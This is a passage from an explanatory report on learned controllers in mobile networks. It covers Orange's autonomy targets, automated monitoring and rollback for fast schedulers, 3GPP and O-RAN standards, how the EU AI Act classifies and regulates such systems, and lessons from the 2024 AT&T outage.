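Orange committed in 2023 to reaching level 4 autonomy by 2025 wherever the business case justified it. Roberto Kung of Sofrecom, Orange's consulting subsidiary, said in TelcoTitans' *Pragmatic Orange picks its way towards ‘high-value’ network autonomy* (2025) that "we don't want to be Level 4 everywhere". Orange's first assessment found none of its national companies in Europe and Africa at level 3. Most are now between levels 3 and 4 for many of the tasks with the highest business value, Orange's Alexis Koalla says in TM Forum's *How business requirements are shaping Orange's AN strategy*. Each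 company chooses where to invest, and energy efficiency and fault management are usually among the top priorities.

Orange's companies assess themselves with a questionnaire from TM Forum, an industry association. The levels record who does a task, not how well, so an operator could raise its score by removing people from a process that works badly. The hand-written proportional-fair rule has chosen devices without human help for many years, so the absence of a person is little evidence of whether the software is learned or risky.

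### Approving a plan and supervising a scheduler

If an agent proposes switching off 200 cells tonight, a reviewer with an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to check the forecast and remove a cell beside a hospital from the list. Human approval is impractical for a scheduler with half-millisecond slots, which makes 2,000 rounds of decisions a second. At 10 seconds per round, a person would need more than five and a half hours to approve one second of scheduling for one cell.

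Operators already have a routine for slow changes. *Network Digital Twin based Architecture for AI driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who review the design and its likely effects beforehand, then make test calls, watch the traffic and check table entries by hand. The paper proposes trying an agent's changes on a digital twin first and leaving critical decisions to people. It is an Internet-Draft that expired in April 2026, so it is only a proposal.

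For fast decisions, people have to do their work in advance. They can limit the agent's actions, for example by setting a minimum share of capacity for each slice, and decide which measurements should trigger a return to the old method. Monitoring and rollback then have to be automatic. Suppose a link-adaptation agent normally has a block error rate of 10 per cent, and a fault raises it to 20. If errors are independent, the rise equals three standard errors after 81 blocks, because 3 × √(0.1 × 0.9/81) = 0.1. At one block per 0.5-millisecond slot, that takes about 40 milliseconds. An engineer who needs a minute to read the alarm and respond would leave the faulty agent in control for another 120,000 slots.

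Lu and colleagues likewise list runtime monitoring and rollback among the requirements for using a policy trained in simulation to run a production network, although even a fast rollback cannot restore calls that have already dropped.

### What the standards provide

3GPP publishes technical specifications, which equipment makers build to, and technical reports, which record studies and impose no requirements. The two are easy to confuse because a report often describes a complete procedure long before any product has to support it.

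| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP TS 28.105, on managing AI | Finished specification | Training and testing models, reporting their performance, activating and deactivating them |
| 3GPP TR 38.843, on AI in the radio link | Completed study | Monitoring models, switching between them and falling back to conventional methods |
| 3GPP Release 19 radio specifications | Finished specifications | Parts of that study, including beam management and positioning |
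| O-RAN Alliance's AI workflow description | Principles for deployment | Training and testing a model before it enters the network |

The radio study considers monitoring a model by comparing its predictions with later measurements, watching overall results such as throughput, or checking whether the inputs still resemble the training data. It does not choose among these methods, which have the same strengths and blind spots as the drift detectors described earlier.

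The O-RAN principle prohibits deploying a completely untrained model in a network, even if the model will keep learning there. It would not rule out a policy tested only in the simulator where it was trained.

TS 28.105 gives an operator a standard way to request a test, read a performance report or switch a learned function off. It sets no minimum accuracy for a traffic forecast, and the operator still has to decide when to switch a function off. The standards constrain learned schedulers even less. 3GPP leaves the scheduling rule open, so a manufacturer can replace a hand-written rule with a neural network without any change to the standards. The manufacturer and the operator must settle between themselves how to show that it works.

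### Which systems the EU AI Act would cover

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which can include public mobile networks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to infrastructure whose operator a member state has formally identified as a critical entity.

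Most of the difficulty lies in defining "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the second criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

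A demand forecaster is the easiest case. The Commission's draft lists systems that predict network load as an example of AI that is not high-risk. A wrong forecast can still lead to congestion, but only if another program or a person acts on it.

A learned scheduler fails the purpose test if its maker sells it to raise throughput. The amending regulation's introduction excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance or automate work, and the Commission's draft excludes network optimisation by name. But the regulation's exclusion applies to the meaning of "safety function", so the second route remains open. A lawyer could argue that a scheduler that stops serving phones endangers anyone trying to call an ambulance.

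The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the argument some support, since it treats a traffic-light controller as high-risk partly because its failure could obstruct ambulances. But *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components as systems that infrastructure does not need in order to function, whereas a base station cannot work without a scheduler. The draft guidelines also require a component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, and a bad schedule damages no equipment. An ordinary learned scheduler is therefore probably outside the high-risk category. It would be much harder to justify excluding one sold specifically to protect emergency calls.

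**An outage-protection system** could fall on either side, depending on what it does:

- If it warns engineers of a likely fault, it resembles a power-grid warning system that the Commission puts outside the category. A false warning there creates no outage, and a person decides what to do.
- If it shuts down equipment to prevent a fire, it is probably high-risk. The Commission's example for digital infrastructure is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.
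- If it automatically moves traffic away from a failing site, the answer is unclear. It protects a service, which the draft does not treat as physical integrity. Recital 55, however, also covers systems that directly protect people's health and safety, so the draft seems narrower than the Act here.

The examples are not fully consistent either. The Commission's page lists a detector of anomalies in power-grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but lists a very similar detector as not high-risk when a human operator checks its findings. A supplier of outage software could reasonably cite either example when classifying its product.

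The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so even the final version would not settle the matter. The draft, written in May, also predates the change in the definition.

### The duties and when they begin

For a system that does count as high-risk, the Act, reproduced in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives most of the work to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider has to:

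- manage risks throughout the system's life and use suitable training data
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- design the system so that people can oversee and stop it
- assess whether it meets these requirements before sale, register it and monitor it afterwards
- report serious incidents.

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment before sale without an outside body. The operator has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

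The oversight duty does not require a person to approve each decision, so a controller that acts every millisecond could comply. The Act also mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust. It requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce harmful feedback loops, which would likely apply to a scheduler that retrains on queues created by its own decisions.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, which can include radio equipment, they begin on 2 August 2028, and separate rules determine whether the AI is high-risk.

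Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption. The European Union's amendment does not specify whether retraining a neural network changes its design. This matters for a learned controller because new weights can change every decision while the architecture and product name stay the same.

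### Emergency calls and the record of hand-written software

One reason to require stricter proof for network controllers than for most other software is that a failure can block emergency calls. Someone who cannot reach an ambulance may not get a second chance, whereas a crashed photo app can be reopened. Callers also don't choose the controller and usually don't know it exists. If an operator installs one policy in thousands of cells, a fault in that policy may affect all of them.

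Defenders of learned control can reply that hand-written automation causes outages too. On 22 February 2024, AT&T lost voice and 5G data service across the United States. That July, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, reported that an employee had added a misconfigured piece of equipment during routine night maintenance. The network responded by entering a "protect mode", which disconnected every device.

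The AT&T outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls, including more than 25,000 to 911. AT&T reversed the change in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because so many phones tried to register again at once. The regulator blamed the configuration error, a lack of peer review, inadequate testing and weak safeguards, and did not attribute the outage to AI.

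The reply rightly compares learned software with existing software, which also fails, but it does not show that learned software fails less often. One outage is not enough to estimate a failure rate for either. The regulator's findings also support strict testing, because AT&T's outage came from an ordinary change that skipped the checks meant to catch problems.

Proving a low outage rate directly would take too long. Suppose conventional software causes one nationwide outage per network every ten years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a learned controller does no worse, operators would need about 30 network-years without such an outage, because the chance of seeing none at the old rate is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Thirty operators could gather that in a year, but only if their failures were independent, which is doubtful if they share a supplier.

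An operator can still limit the effect of any one mistake by starting with a few cells, keeping neighbouring sites on the old software and expanding only after the new controller has handled busy periods and deliberate faults. It also needs to test recovery. In AT&T's 12-hour outage, reversing the change took about two hours, and reconnecting phones to the repaired network took the rest.
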